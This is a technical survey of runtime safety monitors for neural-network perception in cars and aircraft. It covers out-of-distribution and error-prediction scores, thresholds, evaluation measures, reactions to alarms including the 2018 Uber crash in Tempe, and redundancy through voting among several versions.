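The monitor raises an alarm if the largest *pₖ* is below a threshold. This is easy to build and costs almost nothing to run, but softmax discards information. Suppose that a network scores one image 5 for car, 2 for truck and 1 for bus, and another image 10, 7 and 6. The largest softmax value is 0.94 both times, because only the differences between the scores matter. The energy score keeps their overall size:

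*E*(*x*) = −log Σ*ₖ* exp(*zₖ*)

The energy is about −5.1 for the image with the lower scores and −10.1 for the other. The monitor raises an alarm when the energy is too high, so it can reject the image with the weaker evidence and accept the other. Neither score helps when the network has strong evidence for the wrong class. Ferreira and colleagues report that monitors of this kind have shown promise on unfamiliar inputs but seem to perform worse at finding the network's actual errors.

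A third approach measures how far the network's internal values are from those it produced in training. Let *v* be a list of values from one layer, *μ* the average of that list over the training images, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the values vary together. The Mahalanobis distance *d* is given by

*d*² = (*v* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*v* − *μ*)

For a classifier, the monitor usually measures the distance to the nearest of several averages, one for each class. Suppose a layer has only two values, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that they tend to rise and fall together (a correlation of 0.9). The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the average by ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9, because the two values were rarely so different from each other in training. The covariance matrix for a layer with 256 values has almost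 33,000 distinct entries, so estimating it well takes many images.

A box monitor replaces the matrix with simple comparisons. Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, describe the original version, which records the range of each internal value during training and raises an alarm if a new value falls outside its range. With a single box from −3 to 3 in both directions, the monitor would accept the point (2, −2). Engineers therefore divide the training examples into clusters and draw the smallest box around each. If *l* and *u* are the lower and upper limits of box *c*, the monitor accepts *v* when there is at least one box for which

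*l_{c,i}* ≤ *vᵢ* ≤ *u_{c,i}* for every value *i*.

The point (2, −2) falls outside both boxes if one box encloses the examples where both values are high and the other encloses those where both are low. More boxes fit the training data more tightly but also reject more new images that the network would have handled correctly. The designer also has to choose which layer to monitor, and Ferreira and colleagues found no agreed guideline for that choice.

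None of these four methods needs examples of the network's mistakes. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, instead train a second network to predict how well the first will perform. They tried this on a classifier of German speed-limit signs that was right on 98% of clear images:

1. They chose haze and blur as the conditions likely to cause trouble. Haze mixes each pixel *x* with a fog colour *C*, giving (1 − *ε*)*x* + *εC*, where *ε* sets the strength.
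2. They applied every combination of five haze levels and five blur levels to 4,110 images. This gave 25 degraded datasets with 102,750 images in all.
3. They measured the classifier's accuracy on each dataset.
4. They labelled each dataset "normal operation" if accuracy was at least 70%, "limited speed" if it was between 40% and 70%, and "stop" if it was lower. There were 15, 7 and 3 datasets in these groups.
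5. They split the images into training and test data.
6. They trained the second network to predict the label from an image.
7. They tested it, and it gave the right label for 92% of the images.

The 92% is less impressive than it looks. A monitor that always output "normal operation" would score 60%, because 15 of the 25 datasets have that label. The researchers also shuffled the images before splitting them, so differently degraded copies of the same photograph probably ended up in both the training and the test data. And because each label describes a whole dataset, the monitor learns to recognise bad conditions rather than individual mistakes. In a dataset where the classifier is right on 72% of the images, every image is labelled "normal operation", including the 28% it gets wrong.

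Some OMS monitors estimate uncertainty by running the network several times with different neurons switched off at random (Monte Carlo dropout) and measuring how much the answers vary. Disagreement between separately built versions can serve as an alarm in the same way.

### Setting the threshold

A score becomes an alarm only when the designer chooses a threshold. A strict one catches more errors and rejects more correct outputs. The usual procedure takes labelled images that neither the detector nor the monitor used in training:

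1. Run the detector and mark each output as correct or wrong.
2. Compute the monitor's score for each image.
3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, say 5% of correct outputs.
4. Sort the scores of the correct outputs, and place the threshold so that the most suspicious 5% lie beyond it.
5. Count how many of the wrong outputs also lie beyond it. This share is the monitor's coverage.

Setting the false-alarm rate takes fairly little data. With 1,000 correct outputs, the true rate will probably be within about 1.4 percentage points of the intended 5%. Measuring coverage, the share of errors the monitor catches, takes far more because errors are rare. If the detector is wrong on 1% of images, engineers have to label about 10,000 images to find 100 errors. If the monitor catches 80 of them, its true coverage could still plausibly be between about 72% and 88%.

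Both calculations assume that the images are independent, but successive driving images are not, so ten from one second provide little more evidence than one. Dario and colleagues account for this by splitting their data so that no runway appears in both the training and the validation images.

A monitor's threshold can also be unreliable if it is set on images from the component's own training set. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, built a monitor to flag when a detector misses people. They set its threshold on images kept out of the monitor's training, but those images came from the detector's training set. A detector usually makes fewer mistakes on images it trained on, so a threshold that gives a 5% false-alarm rate on them may give a different rate on new images.

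### Three measures and a runway

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, introduced three measures for comparing monitors of any kind, and *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies them to a monitor based on fuzzy logic. Dario and colleagues use a simplified form that treats each image separately. For a test set of *n* images:

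- Safety gain (SG) is the number of wrong outputs that the monitor rejects, divided by *n*.
- Residual hazard (RH) is the number of wrong outputs that it accepts, divided by *n*.
- Availability cost (AC) is the number of correct outputs that it rejects, divided by *n*.

Safety gain (SG) and residual hazard (RH) add up to the detector's own error rate, and coverage is SG/(SG + RH). Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost are each measured as a share of all images, so an availability cost of 10% means that the monitor raised a false alarm on one image in ten.

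Dario and colleagues tested an ODD, an OOD and an OMS monitor on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They defined the ODD by the aircraft's position and attitude. For example, the aircraft had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, with a roll of at most 10° either way. They kept the 7,868 of the public dataset's 12,212 training images that met these conditions and used 6,410 of them, showing 22 runways, to train the detector.

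The ODD monitor checked the position and attitude, the OOD monitor checked the four image properties, and the OMS monitor drew boxes around internal values from near the detector's output. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. The researchers counted the output as wrong if the detector missed the runway, reported a false one, or drew a box whose overlap with the true box was less than 70% of the area the two boxes covered together. By this strict standard, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images.

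The last column below, calculated from the others, gives the error rate among the images that the monitors accepted.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
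| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors caught about 215 of the detector's 447 errors, but they also rejected 688 correct outputs. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, since each added monitor increases the safety gain, but that they still reduce availability too much for safety-critical use.

The last column suggests that the three monitors are less effective than the drop in residual hazard implies. They cut the residual hazard almost in half, but largely by rejecting 40.8% of all images. Rejecting the same share at random would have reduced it to about 12.0%, compared with 10.5% for the monitors. The component was still wrong on 17.7% of the accepted images. The OMS monitor alone kept that error rate nearly as low, at 18.1%, and rejected only about a tenth of the images. Comparing monitors by residual hazard alone therefore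 favours the one that raises the most alarms.

The OOD monitor did hardly better than chance on these images. Even if the engineers cut 1% from both ends of all four ranges, its limits should have excluded at most about 8% of the training images, but it rejected 19.1% of the test images. One likely reason is that the 22 runways in the training images do not cover the range of brightness and colour at the 79 others in the test images. Some of the ODD monitor's false alarms were on test images from outside the ODD, where the detector was sometimes right. Rejecting those images counts as lost availability, although the system was not intended to work there.

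### Noise, fog and blur

Dario and colleagues then degraded the test images with brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog and Gaussian noise (random variation in the pixels), each at three levels of severity. The aircraft's recorded position and attitude stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect the degradation.

Under the mildest Gaussian noise, the detector's error rate rose to 31.9%. The OOD monitor rejected every wrong output, leaving a residual hazard of zero, but it also rejected correct outputs that made up 67.9% of all images. In total, it rejected 99.8% of the test set and accepted about four of 2,212 images. A monitor that always raised an alarm would have done just as well. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for corrupted images because they are rare in practice. This is reasonable for a sudden camera fault, but less so for fog, which can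 last all morning.

The OOD monitor also had the opposite problem of accepting too many images when the detector became less accurate. Under medium frosted blur, the detector's error rate nearly doubled to 38.6%, but the monitor rejected 19.4% of the images, almost the same share as without blur. The blur apparently made the detector less accurate without pushing the four properties far outside their usual ranges.

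The OMS monitor was the best of the three on clear images and among the worst on noisy ones. Under the strongest noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the monitor caught errors on only 4.7% of images, or about 6% of the errors. Dario and colleagues explain that the monitor depends on the detector's internal values, which the noise also disturbs. This is a common-cause failure, which a separate monitor is supposed to prevent. They recommend running the OOD monitor first to remove obviously corrupted images, so that the OMS monitor processes only ordinary ones.

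### Unfamiliar inputs are not the same as wrong outputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) monitors rely on the assumption that a network does well on inputs like its training data and badly on others. Guérin and colleagues argue that detecting unfamiliar inputs is only a rough substitute for detecting wrong outputs, which is what a designer needs. A network often gives correct answers for unfamiliar inputs, and rejecting these reduces availability without improving safety. The network also makes mistakes on familiar inputs, and even a perfect OOD monitor would accept those mistakes.

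They illustrate this with a classifier of small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The classifier is right on 93.7% of the original images. Its accuracy falls to 80.4% when the researchers double the brightness, 55.2% when they triple it and 37.9% when they quadruple it. These figures don't show where "out of distribution" should begin.

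Suppose a designer counts double brightness as OOD and builds a monitor that recognises it perfectly. The system receives 1,000 original images and 1,000 brightened ones. The monitor rejects all the brightened images, though the component is wrong on only 196 of them and right on the other 804. It accepts all the originals, including 63 on which the component is wrong. The monitor has a perfect score as an OOD detector, but about four out of five of its alarms are for correct outputs, and it misses almost a quarter of the errors.

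The boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs is hard to draw even in principle. Guérin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that in data with as many dimensions as images, new examples almost never lie between the training examples. Even ordinary test images require the network to extrapolate, so only the training images are indisputably in distribution. The exception is an object from a class the network does not have, like the dog mentioned earlier. The network's answer is then certain to be wrong, so rejecting it is always right.

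Guérin and colleagues tested six monitors in 54 scenarios that combined two network designs with new classes, altered images and deliberate attacks. They found that very good out-of-distribution (OOD) detection results can give a false impression of safety, and that ranking monitors by those results does not identify the one that best detects errors. They recommend measuring how many wrong outputs a monitor rejects, which engineers can do by running the network on any labelled test set. They also found that a monitor works better if engineers remove the training images that the network gets wrong before fitting the monitor. Otherwise the monitor learns to treat the network's internal values for those images as normal. Dario and colleagues fitted their box monitor only to correct detections.

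### Objects that the detector never reports

A detector that misses a pedestrian may produce nothing for a monitor to score. Softmax scores, energy scores and the internal values used in Dario and colleagues' box monitor all come from objects that the detector has reported. During a landing, a designer can treat an empty list of detections as an error because there should always be a runway ahead, but on a street an empty list is often correct. If the detector reports three parked cars with high confidence and misses a pedestrian, every score may look good.

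A detector's confidence can be a poor guide to whether it has failed. In *TRIM*, one of the monitors that Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested raised an alarm when a lidar detector's highest confidence score was low. It did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.436. AUROC is the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen failure as more suspicious than a randomly chosen success, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The researchers think the monitor did badly because scenes with a missed object tend to contain more objects, so at least one of them is likely to get a high score.

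A monitor for missed objects therefore has to judge the whole scene. Zimmermann and colleagues do this for people in camera images by comparing two networks. One is the detector, YOLOv8. The other is DINO, a general-purpose image network that learned from unlabelled pictures. A trained layer on top converts the internal values of each into a list of 64 numbers, *e*₁ for the detector and *e*₂ for DINO, and the monitor computes the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

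*s* = (*e*₁ · *e*₂) / (|*e*₁| |*e*₂|)

A value near 1 means that the lists point in nearly the same direction, and the monitor accepts the image if *s* is above 0.843. Two random lists of 64 numbers are almost always close to perpendicular, with *s* near 0, so an image for which both networks produce essentially random lists should trigger an alarm by default. The researchers trained the added layers on labelled examples, marking an image unsafe if the detector had missed at least one person in it.

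On 2,693 test images from COCO, the detector alone found 64.3% of the people. With the monitor's threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the accepted images, so it still missed about one in six. That figure excludes people in the rejected images, whom the fallback has to handle because the monitor does not add any detections.

The comparison with OOD methods supports Guérin and colleagues' argument. Three methods that measured how unusual the detector's internal values were had AUROCs between 0.525 and 0.543, barely above chance, while the new monitor reached 0.929. On ordinary photographs, unfamiliarity barely predicted whether the detector had missed someone. However, the new monitor had an advantage because only it had trained on examples of failure. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the angle with an ordinary trained classifier that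 used both networks and the same labels, the detector found 83.7% of the people in accepted images, so the angle contributed less than one percentage point. Most of the gain seems to come from combining the two networks and training on labelled failures.

The monitor did much less well on unfamiliar kinds of picture. In images of rain, snow and fog, which matter most for the car, it raised the share of people found from 66.1% to 71.4%, removing only about 16% of the misses. Across six domains that also included cartoons, sketches and tattoos, the average share rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. These results contradict the statement in Zimmermann and colleagues' conclusion that the monitor also achieves 85% on new visual domains. Running DINO beside the detector also adds significant computation, and the researchers have not yet measured the delay.

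Yatbaz and colleagues designed their monitor to need much less computation. It monitors CenterPoint, a network that detects objects in lidar data, and summarises each channel of the detector's internal values with five statistics: the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles. A small network then processes the summaries from four successive frames, which cover 1.5 seconds. This takes about 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, not counting the time to extract and summarise the values.

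The monitor was trained and tested on nuScenes, a public collection of 20-second driving scenes. A frame counted as a failure if, within 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to each side, the detector missed a road user or placed it more than 3 metres from its true position. Of the 6,019 test frames, 918 (about 15%) were failures. The monitor's AUROC was 0.704, against 0.686 for a version that used one frame at a time, so the extra frames helped only a little. Values from the early and middle layers were the most useful, and adding later ones made the result worse.

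The monitor's effect on a car depends on its threshold. To catch half of the failures, the monitor had to reject 23.9% of the good frames. This rose to 50.2% to catch 80% of failures, and 75.9% to catch 95%. In 1,000 frames with 152 failures, the strictest of these settings would catch about 144 failures and miss 8, but it would also reject about 640 good frames. Only 18% of its alarms would be right, barely above the 15% of all frames that are failures. The frames it accepted would have an error rate below 4%, but the car would have to manage without its lidar detector almost four-fifths of the time. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore propose the monitor as a lightweight signal to combine with other evidence, not as an alarm that a car should act on by itself.

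## What happens after an alarm

When a monitor rejects the detector's list of pedestrians, or a vote ends without a majority, the car has to act without a list. Ferreira and colleagues found that most studies of monitors do not investigate how the system reacts to an alarm. But the reaction can fail too, and some reactions need far more time than the car has.

### Five reactions

The table uses the car from the earlier examples. It travels at 15 m/s, and its brakes take 0.2 s to respond and then slow it at 6 m/s².

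| Reaction | Time and distance used | State the car reaches | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the output and hold the last accepted one | 0.1 s and 1.5 m for each image skipped | None, it only gains time | The last output was right and little has changed |
| Switch to another sensor, network or controller | 0.1 s and 1.5 m if the backup is already running | Normal or restricted driving | The backup does not share the fault |
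| Slow to 10 m/s, braking gently at 2 m/s² | 2.7 s and 34.25 m | Slower driving, with a switching distance of 11.3 m instead of 23.25 m | No hazard within those 34.25 m |
| Hand over to the driver | 5 to 15 s and 75 to 225 m | Manual driving | An able driver, and a car that stays safe in the meantime |
| Brake to a halt | 2.7 s and 21.75 m | Standing still | A place where a stationary car is safe |

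The handover times span the recommendations that Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) collected in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles.

Holding the last output works for a few images at most. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s can get from the kerb into the car's path in about a second. If she stepped out after the last accepted image, the old list shows her on the pavement or omits her.

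Whether a backup helps depends on what caused the alarm. According to Ferreira and colleagues, software can remove haze or water drops from an image, and a spare sensor can replace a broken one. Neither helps with the woman in the padded coat, because the first image was already clear and a second camera would produce a similar one. A lidar layer that registers any solid object would still detect her. Reprocessing an image of a dog won't produce the right answer, because the network has no category for dogs. If the network can't distinguish a car from a truck, the system could fall back on "vehicle", which may be enough for planning.

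Ferreira and colleagues say the most common response to an alarm is to switch to a simpler controller, but a simple controller that can drive without learned perception is hard to build. Designers therefore often rely on the driver or emergency braking instead. A driver may react too slowly in an emergency, and stopping is not safe everywhere.

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) adds an intermediate step to the monitor for the taxiing aircraft. Two networks estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline. One is good overall but slightly biased on one side of the line, while the other is better on that side but makes large errors far out on the opposite side. If the active network no longer meets its requirements, the monitor checks whether the other can do the job, and it switches to the verified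 fallback only if neither can. This keeps the aircraft moving normally more often, but it won't help if both networks fail on the same dark morning images. The benefit of switching between the networks is still unproven, because both steered satisfactorily in simulation, where the controller tolerated their errors.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

If the monitor wrongly rejects 0.1% of the detector's 36,000 outputs an hour, the car makes 36 needless interventions an hour, or about one every 100 seconds. At the 5% false-alarm rate that Zimmermann and colleagues used for their monitor, it would make 1,800 an hour.

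Dangerous errors are much rarer than that. Suppose the detector makes one every 100 hours and the monitor catches 80% of them. Over 100 hours, the monitor would raise 3,600 false alarms and, on average, 0.8 true ones. To raise only one false alarm in that time, its false-alarm rate would have to be one in 3.6 million images, which engineers could not measure on a test set of a few thousand.

One remedy is to react only after three alarms in a row. If false alarms on successive images were independent, the probability of three in a row would be 0.001³, or one in a billion, and the car would intervene needlessly about once in 28,000 hours.

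But successive images are nearly alike, so a shadow that triggers a false alarm in one will probably be in the next one too. Suppose a false alarm is followed by another in the next image 90% of the time, while the overall rate stays at 0.1%. The 36 false alarms an hour then come in about 3.6 episodes averaging ten images each, and 81% of the episodes last at least three images. The car still makes about 2.9 needless interventions an hour, some 80,000 times as many as if false alarms were independent. Most of the reduction from 36 comes from counting each episode as one intervention, and the filter removes only about a fifth of the episodes.

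The filter also delays the switch by 0.2 s, the time between the first and third alarms. The car covers 3 m in that time, so a designer has to increase the switching distance from 23.25 m to 26.25 m. A car can recover some of this distance by preparing its brakes at the first alarm, which does no harm if the alarm is false.

A filter can also make the monitor miss real errors. If the monitor has an independent 80% chance of catching an error in each image, the chance of three consecutive alarms within five images is about 72%. The chance of at least three alarms in any order is 94%, so a "three out of five" rule tolerates a single missed image better. That rule may take 0.4 s to respond, though, and the independence assumption is as doubtful here as it was for false alarms.

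Filtering makes sense for a statistical score, where one alarm is weak evidence, but not for the switching condition, where a single failed check means the backup has to act before the next check.

### The crash in Tempe

A delay added to prevent false alarms played a part in a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. One operator was on board to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the vehicle's data.

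| Seconds before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | 72 km/h | The classification changes repeatedly between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | The system places her partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | She is fully in the car's path, steering round her is no longer possible, and the delay begins |
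| 0.2 | 65 km/h | The delay ends, and the system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 63 km/h | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time. But each time the system changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was walking across the road. It predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

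Uber's system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over, but the system gave no alert when the second began. When the second ended, the system braked up to its limit only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to reduce the force of an impact.

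The car was roughly 22 m from the woman when the delay began, and it covered about 19 m during the delay. Constant braking at 7 m/s² over those 22 m would have cut the impact speed from 63 km/h to about 28 km/h. Removing the delay alone would not have achieved this, because braking that increased at 5 m/s³ would have taken 1.4 s to reach 7 m/s².

The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists but switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and nobody had designed the brake module to choose between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system active. The car avoided her in 17 of them, mostly by slowing enough for her to walk out of its path, and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the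 other three. Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors, but in a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, a standard XC90 also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

That left the operator to intervene, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds until one second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding. It also criticised Uber for removing the second operator from its test vehicles about five months earlier and for rarely checking the videos of the remaining operators.

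Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two operators and a camera that raised an alert when the driver looked away for several seconds. It moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's braking system could stay on. It phased out the one-second delay, let the car brake hard to reduce the force of an impact, and kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed.

### How well people take over

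The alert in Tempe came 0.2 s before the impact, too late for any driver to respond. Liang and colleagues measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, typically turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. They cite a 2019 analysis of 520 cases by Zhang and colleagues, in which the average takeover time was 2.72 s and the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 s.

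At 15 m/s the car covers 41 m in 2.72 s, well beyond the switching distance of 23.25 m. An average driver would not yet have touched the controls when the car reached the pedestrian. A handover can therefore deal with a condition the car detects early, such as fog ahead, but not with a pedestrian the detector has just missed.

Designing for the average driver would also give many people too little time, because takeover times have a long tail. In an experiment by Melcher and colleagues that the review lists, the median was 3.5 s, but the slowest driver took 6.7 s, in which a car travels 186 m at the test speed of 100 km/h. Körber and colleagues found that dense traffic raised the average takeover time for young drivers with no other task from 2.58 to 3.52 s.

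Drivers took over faster in real cars than in simulators, averaging 1.14 s across 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. Those drivers were probably trained testers who were already watching the road, so the average is a poor guide to how quickly someone watching a film would take over.

The first input is also only the start of regaining control. Experiments commonly use a time budget of 7 s, but the review cites evidence that drivers still have a poor grasp of the situation after that long and that 7 s may be too short for most drivers in real traffic. From the studies that recommended a time budget, Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 2.65 s for the takeover itself and another 6 s of margin. A vehicle moving at 15 m/s covers about 130 m in that total time. The total is only a rough guide because the studies based their recommendations on different criteria, from collision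 avoidance to how comfortable drivers felt.

Giving drivers more time to take over does not always help, because they tend to respond more slowly when they have longer and may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues suggest that outcomes improve as the time budget grows and then slowly get worse, but they present this as a hypothesis to be tested. They favour a budget that adapts to the driver, which would require the car to predict each driver's takeover time before it sends the request.

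Handovers are easiest when the car can schedule them. *When there is no rush to take over* examines motorway exits, where the car's departure from its operational design domain is known in advance, so the car can issue the takeover request in stages.

### When the intervention does harm

Suppose the car brakes at 6 m/s² after a false alarm while another car is following 15 m behind at the same speed. If the second driver takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes equally hard, the cars collide after about 2.4 s with a speed difference of 9 m/s (32 km/h). Uber's test vehicles had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not give the causes, so it is unclear how many resulted from needless braking.

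If a score hovers around the monitor's threshold, control can pass back and forth between the learned planner and the fallback several times a second. When the planner would steer round a parked van but the fallback would stay in the lane and brake, the car may neither pass the van nor stop before it. He and Schumann therefore require a switch that cannot alternate rapidly between controllers, and their design can phase one controller out gradually to avoid a jolt. A gradual change is unsuitable for an emergency, because if the braking force builds up over half a second instead of at once, the car needs about 3.7 m more to stop from 15 m/s.

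A fallback that rarely runs can also break without anyone noticing. If a hidden hardware fault disables it once every 10,000 hours on average and engineers test it every 1,000 hours, each fault goes unnoticed for an average of 500 hours. The fallback is then unavailable about 5% of the time. Testing it before every one-hour trip would reduce this to about 0.005%, but would not find a systematic fault, such as a braking program that works only on dry roads.

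Practice matters for human fallbacks too. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures in automation that seldom fails. Improving the detector can therefore make the person supervising it less likely to notice when it does fail.

### Giving control back

The simplest rule returns control as soon as the alarm stops, but this can cause the repeated switching back and forth that He and Schumann want to prevent. A safer rule sets a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away. If the backup takes over when a pedestrian is 23.25 m away, the learned planner might get control back only when the road is clear for 30 m. The detector can keep running in the background, and the monitor can require, say, five seconds of acceptable outputs before returning control.

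This wait reduces availability. With 3.6 false-alarm episodes an hour, each lasting one second on average, the car would be without its detector 0.1% of the time. Waiting five more seconds after each episode would raise this to 0.6%. That is a modest loss, but if episodes were a hundred times as frequent, the car would spend more than half of its time on the fallback.

After five seconds without an alarm, the trigger has gone but the fault may remain. If the padded coat caused the alarm, the alarm stops when the woman leaves the picture, but the detector is just as likely to miss the next person in a padded coat. A designer can allow for this by counting interventions. After three in ten minutes, for example, the car could stay on the fallback until it has stopped somewhere safe, and return to the learned planner only after someone has looked at the recorded images.

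## How several versions are combined by a vote

A monitor can reject a detector's list of pedestrians but cannot supply a better one. If the car runs three detectors and one misses a pedestrian, a vote can pass on the answer of the other two, so the planner still gets a usable list. This requires two more detectors and a voter with rules for when two answers count as the same and what to do when they differ.

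For each image, the system works as follows:

1. It sends an input to every version, either the same image or one from each version's own camera.
2. Each version computes its output.
3. The voter collects the outputs until a deadline and treats any version that has not answered as missing.
4. The voter groups the outputs that it regards as the same answer.
5. It applies a voting rule, such as two out of three.
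6. It passes on the winning answer or reports that there is no decision, in which case the fallback takes over.

A network that gets one image wrong may get another image of the same scene right, so Machida, in *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems*, considers running a single network on images from two cameras. In one example, the network is wrong on 20% of images, and when it is wrong on the first camera's image, it is wrong on the second's 40% of the time. Both answers are then wrong 8% of the time, compared with 4% if the errors were independent.

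### Voting rules

If three versions err independently, each with probability *p*, a two-of-three vote has the same failure probability as triple modular redundancy:

*F* = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

The first term covers the three ways exactly two versions can be wrong, and the second covers all three being wrong. With *p* = 1%, *F* is about 0.03%, or one wrong answer in 3,400. The vote helps only if *p* is below one half. If each version gets a certain kind of image wrong 60% of the time, the vote gets it wrong 65% of the time.

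The table compares this rule with two stricter ones. It assumes that the versions answer a yes/no question, such as whether a pedestrian is in the car's path, ten times a second, and that each is independently wrong 1% of the time.

| Rule | Wrong answers per hour | Images without a decision per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One version, no vote | 360 | 0 |
| Two of three | 11 | 0 |
| Two versions that must agree | 3.6 | 713 |
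| Three versions that must all agree | 0.04 | 1,069 |

Requiring two versions to agree gives fewer wrong answers than a two-of-three vote and needs one fewer version. But it leaves the car without a decision about once every five seconds, so it suits systems that can easily go without an answer for a while. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention the Airbus A310, in which two differently written programs control the slats and flaps, the movable surfaces that give a wing more lift at low speed.

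For a pedestrian detector, missed pedestrians and false alarms also do different amounts of harm. If the designer lets a single "yes" out of three count as a pedestrian, then with the same 1% error rates the car would miss a pedestrian in only one in a million of the images that contain one, but would report a pedestrian in about 3% of the images that don't. Requiring three "yes" votes reverses the two figures. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reports, based on votes from 28 language models on four tasks, that the best threshold depends on how harmful false acceptances and false rejections are, and on how often the models err on the same cases.

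When there are more than two possible answers, the votes may split so that no answer has a majority. McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987), in *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*, give the example of eleven versions whose votes divide 5, 3 and 3. An absolute majority needs six votes, so a majority rule gives no decision. A plurality rule, which they call "consensus majority", picks the answer with five votes and chooses at random in a tie. They recommend the random choice only where a wrong answer does no more harm than no answer. In a car that can brake, a tie should go to the fallback instead.

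The voting rule can matter a lot when the versions are weak. McAllister and colleagues simulated five versions that were right 82%, 76%, 66%, 52% and 36% of the time on a task with four possible answers. Absolute-majority voting was right 73.5% of the time, less often than the best version alone, while plurality voting was right 85.1% of the time.

Weighted voting gives better versions more influence. If version *i* gives the answer *aᵢ* and has weight *wᵢ*, the winner is the answer *a* with the largest total

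*W*(*a*) = Σ *wᵢ*, summed over every version with *aᵢ* = *a*

If the answers are yes/no and the versions make errors independently, the best weight for each version's vote is log((1 − *pᵢ*)/*pᵢ*), where *pᵢ* is its error rate. For example, three versions that are wrong 1%, 10% and 10% of the time get weights of 4.6, 2.2 and 2.2. The two weaker versions can never outvote the best one, so the system is wrong 1% of the time. An unweighted two-of-three vote would be wrong 1.18% of the time, which is slightly worse than using the best version alone.

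Fixed weights reflect average past performance, so a camera-based detector with the best overall record keeps its large weight even in fog, where it may be the worst of the three. Weights can also be set for each answer. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) votes over a language model's solutions to mathematics problems and weights each solution by a separate verifier's score.

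### Agreement and correctness

A voter can observe only whether versions agree, not whether they are right. McAllister and colleagues separate the two with a "correctness factor", the probability that an answer is right given that *i* versions agree on it:

*cᵢ* = P(*i* versions are right) / P(*i* versions agree)

On a yes/no question, all the wrong versions must give the same answer. Suppose three independent versions are each wrong 10% of the time. Exactly two are right 24.3% of the time, and exactly two are wrong 2.7% of the time. A two-to-one majority is therefore right 90% of the time, the same as a single version, because the dissenting vote cancels one of the other two. A unanimous vote is right 99.9% of the time. If the voter reports only the winning answer, the planner can't tell a split vote from a unanimous one, so it can't slow down specifically after a split.

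Wrong versions agree less often when there are more ways to be wrong. If the same three versions had ten equally likely wrong answers, an answer with exactly two votes would be right 98.8% of the time. McAllister and colleagues prove that with *r* possible answers, and all wrong answers equally likely, adding versions makes agreement more trustworthy only if each version is right more often than 1/*r*. With three possible answers, versions that are each right 40% of the time are good enough for a plurality vote among many versions, because each wrong answer gets only 30% of the votes on average.

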